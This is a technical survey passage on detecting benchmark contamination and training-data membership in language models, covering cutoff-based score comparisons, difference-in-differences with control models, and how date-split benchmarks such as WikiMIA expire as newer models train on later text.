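*Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025; updated 2026) provides the most direct evidence that the absence of a drop in scores after the cutoff is weak reassurance. The researchers downloaded 20,277 arXiv papers in mathematics and physics from the 26 months from May 2023 to June 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini turned theorems from the papers into problems that take at least five steps to solve and have one correct answer. After filtering and checks by hand, 1,643 questions from 1,098 papers remained.

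The comparison covered eight models, two each from DeepSeek, OpenAI, Google and Meta, with stated cutoffs from October 2023 to January 2025. Developers routinely train on arXiv, so many of the older papers were probably in the training data. But scores were higher after the cutoff in 14 of 16 comparisons (eight models in two subjects), and the average change across all 16 was a rise of 2.2 points. The two exceptions were in mathematics, where Llama 3.3 70B fell by 5.2 points and o3-mini by 3.5. With about 33 mathematics questions a month and only a few months of questions before these models' cutoffs, chance could easily account for either fall.

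The researchers then made a different kind of question from 400 of the papers. They blanked out five meaningful terms in each abstract and asked three of the models to fill them in. The changes in accuracy after the cutoff, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Written problems, mathematics | Written problems, physics | Fill in the blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | +1.6 | +3.7 | −0.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +1.5 | +5.1 | −2.3 |
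| Llama 4 Scout | +4.1 | +2.5 | −1.5 |

The direction changed even though the source was the same. The falls are small, and with 2,000 blanks in total, each is within about one standard error of zero. The result is clearer on abstracts from an earlier collection of mathematics papers, where scores for GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points.

Zhang, Dev and colleagues conclude that rewriting disguises the source too well for the models to recall it. That is plausible, but the fill-in-the-blank test is also very close to the loss attack, which measures how well the model predicts the next word. Newer abstracts use newer terms, so temporal shift could explain some or all of the drop in fill-in-the-blank scores.

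Their experiment on LiveCodeBench is harder to explain away. They took 400 problems from May 2023 to March 2024 and had o4-mini reword them while keeping the solution the same. For example, a problem about finding two numbers in an array that add up to a target became one about finding two weights with a given total. The clear drop that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had shown on the original problems disappeared on the reworded ones.

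Zhang, Dev and colleagues present this as a reason to distrust score drops. It could also be evidence that the original drop came from leakage. If the later problems had been harder, their reworded versions should have been harder too, and the drop should have remained. This argument depends on the rewording leaving difficulty unchanged across the whole period. The researchers asked o4-mini to keep the difficulty the same, but could not guarantee that it did.

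Rewording should make less difference with questions about facts, because a model that has never read about an event can't answer however the question is worded. On multiple-choice questions about dated events from Wikipedia, GPT-4o mini scored 7.6 points lower after its cutoff with the original wording and 5.0 points lower with the new wording. GPT-4 scored 1.0 point lower with the original wording but 2.8 points higher with the new wording.

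To test whether a paper known to be in a model's training data can go undetected, the team took 40 papers from the public training data of OLMo 2 7B. They used influence functions, which estimate how much a model's answer would change if a given training document had been given more weight in training. The source paper was the most influential of 10,000 sampled training documents for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the rewritten problems. The sample of papers is small, but the difference is large. Someone who has a language model write test questions from old documents may therefore find no drop in scores at the cutoff, even if all those documents were in the training data.

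### What scores alone leave open

Zhang and Stadie prove that no amount of scoring can settle the matter by itself. They write a model's average error m as

$$m(x,g) = m_0(x,g) - L(x,g)$$

where x is the difficulty of a question, g is its date relative to the cutoff, m₀ is the error the model would have made without leakage, and L is the reduction due to leakage. They assume only that L is zero after the cutoff and never negative before it. The quantity of interest is the inflation B, the average of L over the older questions.

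After the cutoff, m and m₀ are equal, so the honest error is visible. Before it, the auditor sees only the difference between m₀ and L. Any honest error between m and the maximum of 1 fits the data equally well, which gives

$$0 \le B \le \mathbb{E}[\,1 - m \mid g < 0\,]$$

and every value in that range is possible. If a model answers 60% of the older questions correctly, its error is 0.40 and the inflation could be anything from 0 to 60 points. Ten times as many questions would measure the 60% more precisely without narrowing the range.

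Equal scores before and after the cutoff do not rule out contamination. A model might score 45% on both sets of questions because the older ones were harder, but leakage raised its score on them from 35%.

Few people would believe the far end of the range, where a model that solves 45% of new problems would have solved none of the old ones. Reasonable assumptions about difficulty can rule out most of the range, but the theorem shows that they have to come from outside the scores, for example from a second model's results on the same questions.

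### A comparison of two models

In this invented example, model A scores 60% on questions dated before its cutoff and 45% on questions dated after it. Model B, whose cutoff is later than the date of the last question, takes the same test.

| | Before A's cutoff | After A's cutoff | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| Model B | 70% | 65% | 5 points |

Nothing about B's own training changes at A's cutoff, so its fall of 5 points is an estimate of how much harder the later questions are. Subtracting it from A's fall leaves an excess of 10 points:

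$$(60 - 45) - (70 - 65) = 10$$

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It works even if B is better or worse than A overall, because the subtraction removes any constant gap between them. The 10 points can be attributed to leakage only if several conditions hold.

The dates must be right. If A trained on some of the questions counted as later, leakage raises its later score and makes the excess too small. The relevant date is therefore the end of A's training data, not an earlier stated or effective cutoff. If B's cutoff actually fell partway through the later questions, B would have no leaked answers from that point on, so its score would fall too far and the excess would again be too small.

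For the comparison to work, B's own leakage must be about the same on both sides of A's cutoff. B could have trained on all of the questions, but the older ones have had longer to spread across the web. If B memorised more of the older questions, part of its 5-point fall is due to leakage and the true figure for A is above 10 points.

The comparison also assumes that harder questions lower both models' scores by the same number of points. This is doubtful when one model is close to a perfect score. If B had fallen from 95% to 92%, it would have lost only 3 points to A's 15, but its error rate would have risen by 60% (from 5% to 8%), compared with 37.5% for A (from 40% to 55%). Which model got worse by more would then depend on whether the analyst compared points or proportional changes in error rate. With B's scores at 70% and 65%, the problem is milder, and A's fall is larger on either measure.

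The condition most likely to fail is that the models lose legitimate knowledge at the same rate. Suppose many of the later questions involve a programming library released just after A's cutoff. The library's manual is in B's training data but not in A's, so A's score falls further even if no answers leaked. The 10 points are fairly good evidence of leakage if the questions are self-contained puzzles about algorithms, and poor evidence if they are about current events. Using only questions from close to A's cutoff helps, because knowledge goes out of date gradually while leakage should stop abruptly.

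The excess must also be too large to be explained by chance. If the two models' answers were unrelated, 200 questions on each side of the cutoff would give the excess a standard error of about 6.8 points, so an excess of 10 points could plausibly be chance. With 1,000 questions on each side, the standard error would be 3.0 points, and the same excess would be hard to dismiss as chance. The models will tend to succeed on the same questions, which makes the error somewhat smaller. To account for this, the analyst should estimate the error by resampling the questions for both models together.

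An older model, with a cutoff before all of the questions, would avoid B's own leakage. But older models are usually weaker, and a weak model's scores may barely respond to changes that affect a strong model's. When Zhang and Stadie used an early GPT-4 as the control for GPT-4o on LiveCodeBench, the excess was 14 to 17 points, compared with about 9 for newer controls. Zhang and Stadie rejected the larger figure because the early model's scores rose and fell quite differently from GPT-4o's over time.

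### How well the comparison works in practice

Zhang and Stadie tried the method on 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems from May 2023 to April 2025. They intended this as a positive control, since contamination there is already well documented and the method should detect it. They tested GPT-4o, with a cutoff of October 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a cutoff of April 2024, and used models with 2025 cutoffs as controls. For each model, they compared scores on problems from the 160 days before its cutoff with scores on problems from the 160 days after. They then repeated the comparison at other dates, where scores should not change.

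GPT-4o had an excess fall of 9.0 points at its own cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had one of 9.5 points at its own. Neither model had a significant excess fall at any of the other five dates tested for it. General changes in the contests are unlikely to explain excess falls at a different date for each model. GPT-4o's result remained significant when easy, medium and hard problems were compared separately, while Claude's became borderline.

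But the case for contamination in LiveCodeBench came largely from falling scores, so the positive control is less independent than it seems. The same design also failed on a newer model, GPT-5, which had an excess of −11.9 points at its cutoff. It scored much better on later problems than the controls' record predicted. Leakage can't explain a negative excess, so the models must have responded differently to the later problems. This error is larger than either of the two positive findings. GPT-5 Mini and Kimi K2, two other models with cutoffs in 2024, had excesses close to zero.

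A better test of the method is to plant the leakage. Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a Qwen model on the same 95 million tokens of ordinary text, mixed with invented news reports about forecasting questions. They removed the outcomes from one copy's reports but not the other's. On questions with no planted reports, the copies did equally well. With 64 reports per question, the copy that had read the outcomes gained 0.063 on the forecasting score. Comparing scores before and after the artificial cutoff showed a clear jump for that copy and no significant one for the other.

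The jump was 0.052, but the average gain on the affected questions was only 0.024. One reason is that 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", so the model learned to lean towards "no" in general and did worse on later questions, where "yes" was more common. Comparing scores doesn't distinguish a model that gained on old questions from one that lost on new ones, so the size of a jump is an unreliable guide to how much leakage raised the score, even where leakage certainly occurred.

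The method mostly found nothing on real forecasting questions. Five models looked better before a test date in July 2025 than after it, but none had a significant excess once Zhang and Stadie subtracted GPT-5's change over the same period. This subtraction reduced the gap for Qwen3.5 35B from 0.060 to 0.020. With the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo as the control, the gap would have been 0.055, so the result depends heavily on the choice of control. These tests could have missed real effects of up to about 0.05 for some models and 0.10 for others.

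GPT-5.5 was the exception. It could be compared with a cleaner reference, because related OpenAI models had made forecasts before the events took place, and those forecasts could not contain leaked outcomes. GPT-5.5's advantage over them dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, compared with jumps of up to 0.048 at dates where no cutoff fell. The finding needs to be repeated on more questions, because only 60 came from before the cutoff and a comparison with models from other companies gave a smaller drop of 0.034 that could be chance.

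If the comparison is sound for the whole set of older questions, an auditor can correct the score by subtracting the inflation:

$$\text{Score}_{\text{adjusted}} = \text{Score}_{\text{measured}} - B$$

Model A's 60% on the older questions would become 50%. This is a stronger claim than saying there is a jump at the cutoff, because the jump covers only questions from around that date. An old problem that has been widely copied may have leaked far more than one from the month before the cutoff.

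For this reason, Zhang and Stadie did not publish an adjusted LiveCodeBench score for GPT-4o. They tried to estimate how it would have scored on the older problems by extending the trend in its later scores backwards. The correction ranged from adding 10.5 points to subtracting 17.2, depending on the fitted curve and the number of months included. The 9.0-point estimate therefore applies to problems from around October 2023, and subtracting it from the model's overall score is not valid.

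## How a time-split benchmark goes out of date

Researchers often download a benchmark that its builders labelled years ago for other models. A text is a non-member only with respect to a particular model's training data, so a label that was correct for those models can be wrong for a newer one.

Two Anthropic models show how quickly a time-split benchmark can go out of date. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page, Fable 5 was released on 9 June 2026 and its training data ends in January 2026. According to the *Claude Fable 5.1* page, Fable 5.1 was released twelve weeks later, on 1 September, and its training data ends in June 2026. A news article from April 2026 is therefore a non-member for Fable 5 but a possible member for Fable 5.1.

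Labels can also be wrong when someone tests an older model. A Wikipedia page from 2022 is a plausible member for a model from 2024 but a non-member for Pythia, whose training data ends in 2020. WikiMIA avoids this problem by taking its members from before 2017, at least six years before its non-members.

Dated test questions also stop working as a contamination test once a model's cutoff is later than all of them. The LiveCodeBench problems that Zhang and Stadie used run from May 2023 to April 2025, and GPT-4o's cutoff falls within that period. For a model with a 2026 cutoff, there are no clean later problems to compare them with, so similar scores across the two years would not be evidence against leakage.

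### How non-members become members

A time-split benchmark goes out of date mainly because later models train on newer data. Benchmark builders choose Wikipedia because model developers habitually train on it, so a page from 2023 is likely to end up in the training data of most later models. In *MIA-Tuner*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2024) called WikiMIA "somewhat outdated" the year after its publication. They considered it suitable only for models from before January 2023 and built a replacement, WikiMIA-24, with a cutoff of 1 March 2024.

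LLaMA-2, which came out in 2023, has been cited as an example of a model too new for WikiMIA. That is cautious, because the model's main training data ends in September 2022, before any of WikiMIA's non-members existed. Researchers who go by release dates can retire a benchmark earlier than necessary.

Publishing a benchmark creates new copies of its texts. Fu and colleagues put WikiMIA-24 on GitHub, a site that developers often collect from, and papers quote examples, as Zhang and colleagues did with WikiMIA's pages on the Academy Awards and the Tokyo Marathon. These copies can reach a model even if its developer deliberately left out Wikipedia, in the same way that Wikipedia articles entered FalconRW from other websites. A benchmark file also contains the exact extracts that a detector will score, and a file of test questions may include the answers.

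A company can also update a model without changing its name. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page describes snapshots as a way to lock in a specific version, but the only name it lists is gpt-6-astra. A researcher who repeats a test under that name six months later has no dated identifier to confirm that the model hasn't changed. As a precaution, the researcher could repeat the event questions from the original date check.

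### When companies withdraw the older models

Anyone who has downloaded Pythia can keep testing it, and labels that are correct for it will stay correct. But a commercial model is available only while a company serves it. Yi and Li point out that companies retire the versions that fit a benchmark and replace them with versions trained on later text, until the benchmark has no suitable commercial model left.

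This happened to WikiMIA-24, which has a cutoff of March 2024. When Yi and Li ran their experiments, the oldest Gemini model they could use was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which has a knowledge cutoff of June 2024 and had therefore probably trained on the benchmark's texts. Gemini 1.5, with a cutoff of November 2023, would have been suitable but was no longer available. Yi and Li therefore built WikiMIA-25, with non-members from March to September 2025.

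WikiMIA-25 is starting to have the same problem. Its labels are valid for Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the models Yi and Li tested, which has a stated cutoff of January 2025. But on 18 September 2026, Google limited the Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had actively used them before. Although Google has not deprecated the models, a new research group would have trouble repeating the Gemini experiment.

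Companies promise access for only about a year. Anthropic says it will not retire Fable 5 before 9 June 2027 or Fable 5.1 before 1 September 2027, each a year after release. On its *GPT-6 Astra* page, AWS makes a similar promise for the model on its cloud service until 8 September 2027. Building a benchmark takes up part of that year. In the earlier GPT-6 Astra example, the non-members start on 1 October 2026. A builder who collects three months of text and publishes in January 2027 can count on about eight months of access through AWS.

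### What expiry does to a detector's score

Let A be a detector's AUC when all labels are correct. Suppose a newer model has trained on a share c of the supposed non-members, and these now score like the members. In a random pair of one member and one supposed non-member, the non-member label is still correct with probability 1 − c, and the member wins with probability A. Otherwise both texts are members, and each is equally likely to win. The measured AUC is therefore

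$$\text{AUC} = (1-c)A + \frac{c}{2}$$

This is the earlier formula for labelling errors, with all the errors among the non-members. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (Ke, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.743 for its detector on WikiMIA with the open model GPT-NeoX-20B, so 0.74 is a realistic value for A. The AUC then falls to 0.37 + 0.25 = 0.62 when half the non-members have expired, and to 0.50 when all of them have.

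If this were the whole story, expiry would be easy to notice. But the expired texts are still newer than the members, so they need not score like them. Let B be the AUC that date differences alone would produce if the model had trained on both groups. Then

$$\text{AUC} = (1-c)A + cB$$

With A = 0.74, the measured AUC is:

| Share of non-members expired (c) | B = 0.50 | B = 0.60 | B = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
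| 0% | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

In the last column, every non-member label is wrong and the detector still scores 0.70. A good score therefore cannot show that a benchmark is still valid. Nor does the size of a fall reveal how many labels have expired. Solving for c gives

$$c = \frac{A - \text{AUC}}{A - B}$$

A drop in measured AUC from 0.74 to 0.70 means that 17% of the non-members have expired if B is 0.50, and that all of them have if B is 0.70. A is also unknown in practice, because the newer model may memorise more or less than the older one.

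B could be high or low. A model that has trained on text from 2023 no longer gives the name "ChatGPT" a low probability, which should bring B closer to 0.5. But a page from 2014 has had more time to spread across the web than one from 2023, so the model may have trained on more copies of it, which could raise B. B can fall below 0.5 if the newer texts are easier to predict.

Yi and Li's results on Pythia-6.9B suggest that detectors can score higher when the non-members are newer. Pythia was not trained on the non-members in either WikiMIA or WikiMIA-25, and both benchmarks take their members from before 2017. On 32-word extracts, all eleven detectors that Yi and Li ran on both benchmarks had a higher AUC on WikiMIA-25. The loss attack's AUC rose from 0.635 to 0.730, and its TPR at 5% FPR rose from 13.7% to 36.3%. The model was the same in both tests, so the most likely cause is that the newer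 non-members date from longer after its training data. Differences in how the builders selected pages may also have contributed, and the WikiMIA-25 test used only 110 non-members.

TPR at 5% FPR is more sensitive to expiry than AUC. If expired non-members score like members, a threshold that catches a given share of members also catches the same share of them. These false alarms alone must stay within the 5% limit, so c × TPR can be at most 5%, or

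$$\text{TPR} \le \frac{0.05}{c}$$

With half the labels expired, even a perfect detector could identify only 10% of members.

### A benchmark that was partly out of date at birth

The limit on TPR is useful for checking Yi and Li's own result for Claude Haiku 4.5 on WikiMIA-25. Anthropic says the model's training data runs to July 2025, which covers five of the seven months the non-members come from. If the non-member pages are spread evenly over the seven months, up to 71% of them could have been in the training data.

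Yi and Li's detector had an AUC of 0.867 on this model and identified 51.3% of members at a 5% false positive rate. If a text's date made no difference to detection, the detector would flag expired non-members as often as members, and these rates would allow at most about 10% of the non-members to have expired (0.05 / 0.513). This limit is rough because it rests on about five false positives.

Perhaps few of the pages were in the model's training data. Anthropic gives February 2025 as Haiku 4.5's reliable knowledge cutoff, which suggests that the training data covers the following months thinly. Or perhaps many of the pages were in the training data, and the detector was responding to their age.

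The detector's design makes the second explanation plausible. It puts seven known non-members in front of each text and measures how the model's predictions change. Those seven pages are from 2025, so they may help the model predict other pages from 2025 whether or not it has trained on them. In a test on WikiMIA with Pythia-6.9B, Yi and Li chose the non-members for each text by their similarity to it. AUC was 0.777 with the most similar ones and 0.583 with the least similar. A detector that depends this much on resemblance to known non-members could still score well after the non-member labels are out of date.

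### Which benchmarks still fit which models

The table compares the three Wikipedia benchmarks with models from different years. The Claude dates come from Anthropic's help page and, for Fable 5.2, Anthropic's model list. OpenAI gives 30 April 2026 as GPT-6 Astra's knowledge cutoff, but collected some data until August. Google DeepMind gives March 2026 on its *Gemini 3.8 Flash* page, but warns that the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025 in some domains.

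| Model | Latest date given | WikiMIA (from January 2023) | WikiMIA-24 (from March 2024) | WikiMIA-25 (March to September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 2020 | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Claude Opus 3 | August 2023 | Mostly expired | Valid | Valid |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | July 2025 | Expired | Expired | Partly expired |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | Expired | Expired | Expired, with some doubt |
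| GPT-6 Astra | August 2026 | Expired | Expired | Expired |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | Expired | Expired | Expired |

"Valid" means only that the non-member labels hold. Pythia has a row of valid entries, but WikiMIA is still a poor test of membership on Pythia because the members and non-members differ so much in date. "Expired" means that the dates no longer rule out training on the non-members, not that anyone has found them in the training data.

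Google DeepMind warns that Gemini 3.8 Flash's knowledge stops at January 2025 in some domains. If Wikipedia is one of them, the model may not have trained on any of WikiMIA-25's non-members, and their labels could still be correct. But the model page does not name the domains, and thin knowledge of a period is weak evidence that the training data contains nothing from it. A researcher should therefore treat the labels as expired for this model.

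None of the three benchmarks is safe to use with the 2026 models in the table. The newest one stopped being safe less than a year after its last non-member appeared, at least for these developers' models.

### Why researchers still use WikiMIA

WikiMIA remains a standard test for new detectors in 2026. *Gap-K%* (2026) reports results on it for five models. Ke and colleagues, writing in September, used the benchmark with GPT-Neo-2.7B, Mamba-2.8B, OPT-6.7B, Pythia-12B and GPT-NeoX-20B, choosing models whose release dates were compatible with the split. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PDR*, used similar models, the largest being OPT-66B. All the models these two teams named date from 2023 or earlier.

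This is a reasonable way to keep the labels correct. These models are free to download and provide token probabilities, and years of published results make comparison easy. But a detector that works on them may not work on a commercial model from 2026, which is likely to be much larger and to have had much more post-training.

The reported improvements are also small compared with the effect of date. On WikiMIA, Ke and colleagues' detector had an average AUC of 0.696, against 0.679 for the next best. *Gap-K%* gained 2.1 to 2.6 points over an earlier detector, and the method in *PDR*, which gives more weight to the first words of a text, gained up to 4.7 points at 128 words. The loss attack on Pythia gained 9.5 points when Yi and Li moved from WikiMIA to WikiMIA-25. A new detector could gain a few points by being slightly better at recognising old text.

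Researchers have also been adjusting detectors to do well on the same few hundred pages since 2023. Some of the progress is probably specific to those pages, even if each team chose its settings honestly.

The risk is greater for detectors that learn from labelled examples. *Token-Level Likelihood-Array Regression for Membership Inference and AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) fits a regression to WikiMIA's labels and tests it on held-out texts. The regression beats every rival on all five models, where the best rival's AUCs range from 0.765 to 0.871. But a regression trained on these labels can learn any difference between old and new pages that appears in the model's probabilities. The experiment also pools all 1,650 extracts, so extracts of the same page may appear in both the training and test sets, as in Zhang and colleagues' fine-tuning study.

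Later papers can also misstate the details of an old benchmark. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) uses WikiMIA on nine models and describes the benchmark's non-members as passages from copies of Wikipedia dated after 1 February 2018, but Shi and colleagues required pages created after 1 January 2023. The mistake puts the cutoff almost five years too early. With a 2018 cutoff, the non-member labels would be unsafe even for Pythia, whose training data includes Wikipedia from 2020.

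Some researchers have begun to use old and new benchmarks together. Niu and colleagues report results on WikiMIA, a 240-text subset of WikiMIA-25, and MIMIR, which has no date split. Ke and colleagues also tested on MIMIR, but put those results in an appendix. The MIMIR results are better evidence than the WikiMIA ones of whether a detector finds training data, provided the researchers used MIMIR's mild overlap filter.

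### What a builder can certify at release

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, sort contamination into five types according to how information about an answer reaches the model:

- Direct: the test items are in the training data.
- Derivative: the training data contains the documents from which the examiners wrote the items.
- Temporal: the training data covers the outcome that the model is supposed to predict.
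- Distributional: the items are new, but they follow a pattern that is very common in the training data.
- Acquired: the model finds the answer during the test, for example by searching the web.

A private test set prevents only direct contamination. Questions about events after the cutoff also prevent temporal contamination, but they can still follow old templates, and a model with web access can look up the answers.

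Angulo and colleagues argue that nobody can certify a benchmark as free of acquired contamination at release, because such contamination depends on the particular run. The builder does not know which models people will test later or which tools they will give them. The person who reports a score therefore has to record whether the network was off during the run and whether anyone reviewed the transcripts.

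Angulo and colleagues treat the other four types as properties that a builder can assess once, at release, and that don't change in later uses. This is true only for a fixed set of training data. Each new model is trained on different data, so a benchmark that was clean for Fable 5 may not be clean for Fable 5.1. They themselves note that static files leak into training data over time. Even if a builder certifies when the texts first appeared, whether they are non-members has to be checked again for each model.

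Their proposed disclosure form suits this situation because "unknown" is a valid answer, to be given with a reason. In their worked example, a clinical genomics test, the entry for temporal contamination is "unknown" because the models' cutoffs are self-reported and outsiders cannot verify them. Of the 38 system cards, benchmark papers and outside evaluations they examined, only 8% fully explained how they dealt with temporal contamination, and another 8% mentioned it. The sample is small and half of it comes from seven organisations, so these figures are only a rough guide to the field.

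A useful release note for a time-split benchmark would give the first and last publication dates of the non-members and the date the files became public. The description "non-members first published between 1 March and 30 September 2025" will still be true in ten years, even though "unseen by language models" may be false within months.

### Checking an old benchmark before reusing it

Suppose a researcher in December 2026 wants to test a detector on an existing date-split benchmark. The following check starts with the cheapest step.

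1. Compare the dates. Take the first non-member date from the benchmark's original paper or files, not from a later description. It should fall on or after the safe date for the model under test. WikiMIA-25 fails for GPT-6 Astra at this point, and no later step can rescue it. If the benchmark comes in dated batches, as StackMIA does, the researcher may be able to drop the expired months and keep the rest.

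2. Look for the non-members in the training data. This is possible with open models. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) took 1,000 arXiv papers from after 2025 as non-members and used OlmoTrace, a search tool for the training data of the OLMo models, to confirm that they were absent. With a closed model, the researcher can ask about the events in the non-members, with search off. A model that knows who won the 2023 Tokyo Marathon may not have trained on WikiMIA's page about it, but it has trained on text from after the race, so the label is no longer safe.

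3. Run a blind baseline. *CheckMIABench* uses three kinds of classifier (logistic regression, a random forest and a neural network), which is better than relying on one. It tests them on 1,000 texts from each group. WikiMIA's largest set has only 776 texts in total, so the researcher would need to use cross-validation and accept a wider margin of error.

4. Estimate B by running the detector on a model for which the benchmark has fully expired. For WikiMIA, Llama 3.1 is a candidate, since its stated cutoff is December 2023 and all the non-members are from that year or earlier. If the detector scores 0.70 on Pythia and 0.68 on Llama 3.1, little of the Pythia result can count as evidence of membership. The estimate is rough because the models differ in size, and because Llama 3.1 may have trained on fewer copies of the newer pages. An older control model would provide a second estimate of the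 effect of date.

Shuffling the labels cannot replace these steps. *The Attribution Blind Spot* reports that its AUC returned to about 0.50 after ten random shuffles. This is a good test for software faults, but a benchmark whose non-member labels were all out of date would also pass, because shuffling removes the date difference between the groups labelled member and non-member.

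## Moving the cutoff forward

When a benchmark fails the date check, the obvious remedy is to collect newer non-members. Two groups have done this for WikiMIA, and both kept the old members:

| | WikiMIA | WikiMIA-24 | WikiMIA-25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Before 2017 | Before 2017 | January 2015 to December 2016 |
| Non-members | From January 2023 | From March 2024 | March to September 2025 |
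| Smallest gap | 6 years | 7 years 2 months | 8 years 2 months |

Fu and colleagues built WikiMIA-24 for open models such as LLaMA-2, Mistral and Gemma, and Yi and Li built WikiMIA-25 for commercial models from 2025. WikiMIA-25 has 759 pairs of members and non-members at 32 words, 875 at 64 and 529 at 128. At 128 words, the standard error for a method performing at chance is 0.018, about half of WikiMIA's 0.037. Yi and Li lost this extra precision in their own tests because they used only 120 texts from each group to limit the cost.

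### SimMIA on three commercial models

The cost comes from the repeated sampling in their text-only detector, SimMIA. At each position, it averages the similarity in meaning between the sampled words and the real word, with 1 for an exact match. It then compares this score, s, with and without a block P of seven known non-members in front of the text:

$$\text{SimMIA}(x) = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i}\frac{s(x_i \mid P, x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})}{s(x_i \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})}$$

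Putting unseen text in front of a member tends to disturb the model's predictions more than putting it in front of a non-member. For example, if the average word probability in a member drops from 0.92 to 0.74, the ratio is about 0.80, while a non-member that stays at 0.70 has a ratio of 1. The score is the negative of this ratio, so the member scores higher, at −0.80 compared with −1.

With ten samples per position, a 32-word text requires 620 sampled words. Testing all 759 pairs would take about 940,000 per model.

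In September 2026, Niu and colleagues published a rerun of SimMIA, also on 120 texts from each side of WikiMIA-25. The table gives AUCs for the version above and for a stricter one that counts only exact matches:

| Model | Scoring | Yi and Li | Niu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Similar words | 0.867 | 0.605 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Exact matches | 0.808 | 0.657 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Similar words | 0.754 | 0.741 |
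| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Exact matches | 0.774 | 0.757 |
| GPT-5-Chat | Similar words | 0.757 | 0.833 |
| GPT-5-Chat | Exact matches | 0.902 | 0.906 |

The Gemini results held up, but the Claude result did not. TPR at 5% FPR on Claude fell from 51.3% to 6.2%, barely above chance. The cause is unclear. The fall in AUC is far too large for sampling error, and the model probably didn't change, because Yi and Li used an identifier that Anthropic ties to fixed weights. The two teams may have drawn different texts or different pages for the block in front, but Yi and Li found that choosing that block at random usually moved AUC by only a few points. Yi and Li's own figures for GPT-5-Chat also vary, from 0.757 in their main results to 0.820 in a later experiment.

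The rerun also undermines the estimate that at most about 10% of WikiMIA-25's non-members had expired for Claude Haiku 4.5. With the new TPR, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 81%, which is higher than the bound from the dates alone.

### Whether the training data ended before March 2025

WikiMIA-25's labels are safe only for a model whose last training data predates March 2025, and none of the three developers' pages establishes this.

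Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5* page gives July 2025 as the training data cutoff. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* says the public internet data runs to February 2025 and lists other material, including private third-party data, without dates. The web crawl may have stopped in February, with only the other material continuing until July, in which case few of the new Wikipedia pages would be in the training data. But Anthropic's *Choosing a model* page says Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on public information through July 2025, so Anthropic does not always reserve the later date for private material. It is safer to treat everything up to July as a possible member.

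Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash* page lists a knowledge cutoff of January 2025 and a latest update in June 2025, but gives no separate date for the last training data. Text from March to June is probably unseen, and text from July onwards is safe to use as non-member text if the model tested was the June version.

GPT-5-Chat has the earliest stated cutoff, 30 September 2024, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 Chat* page. But post-training can add newer text, so *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) concludes that any test published before a model's release carries some risk of contamination. By that standard, WikiMIA-25 has no safe non-members for Claude Haiku 4.5, which was released on 15 October 2025.

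Repeating these tests is also getting harder. Google has restricted Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic promised to keep Claude Haiku 4.5 available only until 15 October 2026, and OpenAI has deprecated GPT-5-Chat, which never had a dated version. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* page describes a similar service, but that service can't substitute for GPT-5-Chat because its stated cutoff is 31 August 2025 and OpenAI regularly changes the model behind the name.

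### The cost of moving only the non-members

Each renewal of WikiMIA widened the gap between members and non-members by about a year. The higher scores on Pythia-6.9B, already noted for WikiMIA-25, also appear on WikiMIA-24. Fu and colleagues tested the model on texts of 128 tokens, and Yi and Li on texts of 32 words:

| Detector | WikiMIA to WikiMIA-24 | WikiMIA to WikiMIA-25 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss attack | 0.651 to 0.714 | 0.635 to 0.730 |
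| Min-K% Prob | 0.695 to 0.759 | 0.695 to 0.773 |
| Zlib | 0.675 to 0.737 | 0.641 to 0.722 |

The wider date gap is the most likely cause, but the samples are small and contain different events. For Min-K% Prob, the rise of 0.078 on WikiMIA-25 is only about 1.8 standard errors. The similar rise on WikiMIA-24 makes chance less likely. However, the wider gap doesn't explain why the neighbourhood attack's score barely changed on Pythia (0.676 and 0.671), or why the loss attack's score rose by only 0.015 on LLaMA-7B.

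A detector trained on labelled examples can gain even more from a wide time gap. Fu and colleagues' method, MIA-Tuner, trains a short prefix for the model on 80 members and 80 non-members. Its average AUC on the plain versions of Pythia, Falcon and LLaMA was 0.90 on WikiMIA and 0.99 on WikiMIA-24. They take these scores as evidence that a model can detect its own training data. But a word-count classifier reaches 0.99 on WikiMIA without querying any model, so MIA-Tuner may mostly have learned to distinguish old pages from new ones.

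### Moving the members as well

To keep the gap from growing, a builder has to move the members forward too. WikiMIA-25 could have taken its members from March to September 2024, the same months as its non-members, one year earlier.

The case for moving the cutoff forward is stronger for general web pages than for Wikipedia. Thomas and colleagues found that, in three large collections of web text, the mix of subjects and parts of speech moved further from its 2013 starting point in nearly every year. Documents also became longer and easier to compress. Some of the change came from Common Crawl, which widened its coverage in 2017, and the number of distinct sites in the collections doubled or tripled. Web pages from before 2017 would therefore differ from recent ones partly because Common Crawl found them differently.

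One advantage of keeping the old members is that they work for both Pythia and GPT-5. A benchmark with members from 2024 wouldn't work for the older open models that researchers use for comparison.

It is also less certain that a commercial model was trained on a page from 2024, and confirming this requires open training data, as Shi and colleagues note when they present OLMo-Detect.

Missing members still seem a smaller problem than a wide date gap. They pull a detector's AUC towards 0.5, so the benchmark may miss real memorisation. A wide date gap more often makes text look memorised when it isn't, which is worse for anyone alleging contamination.

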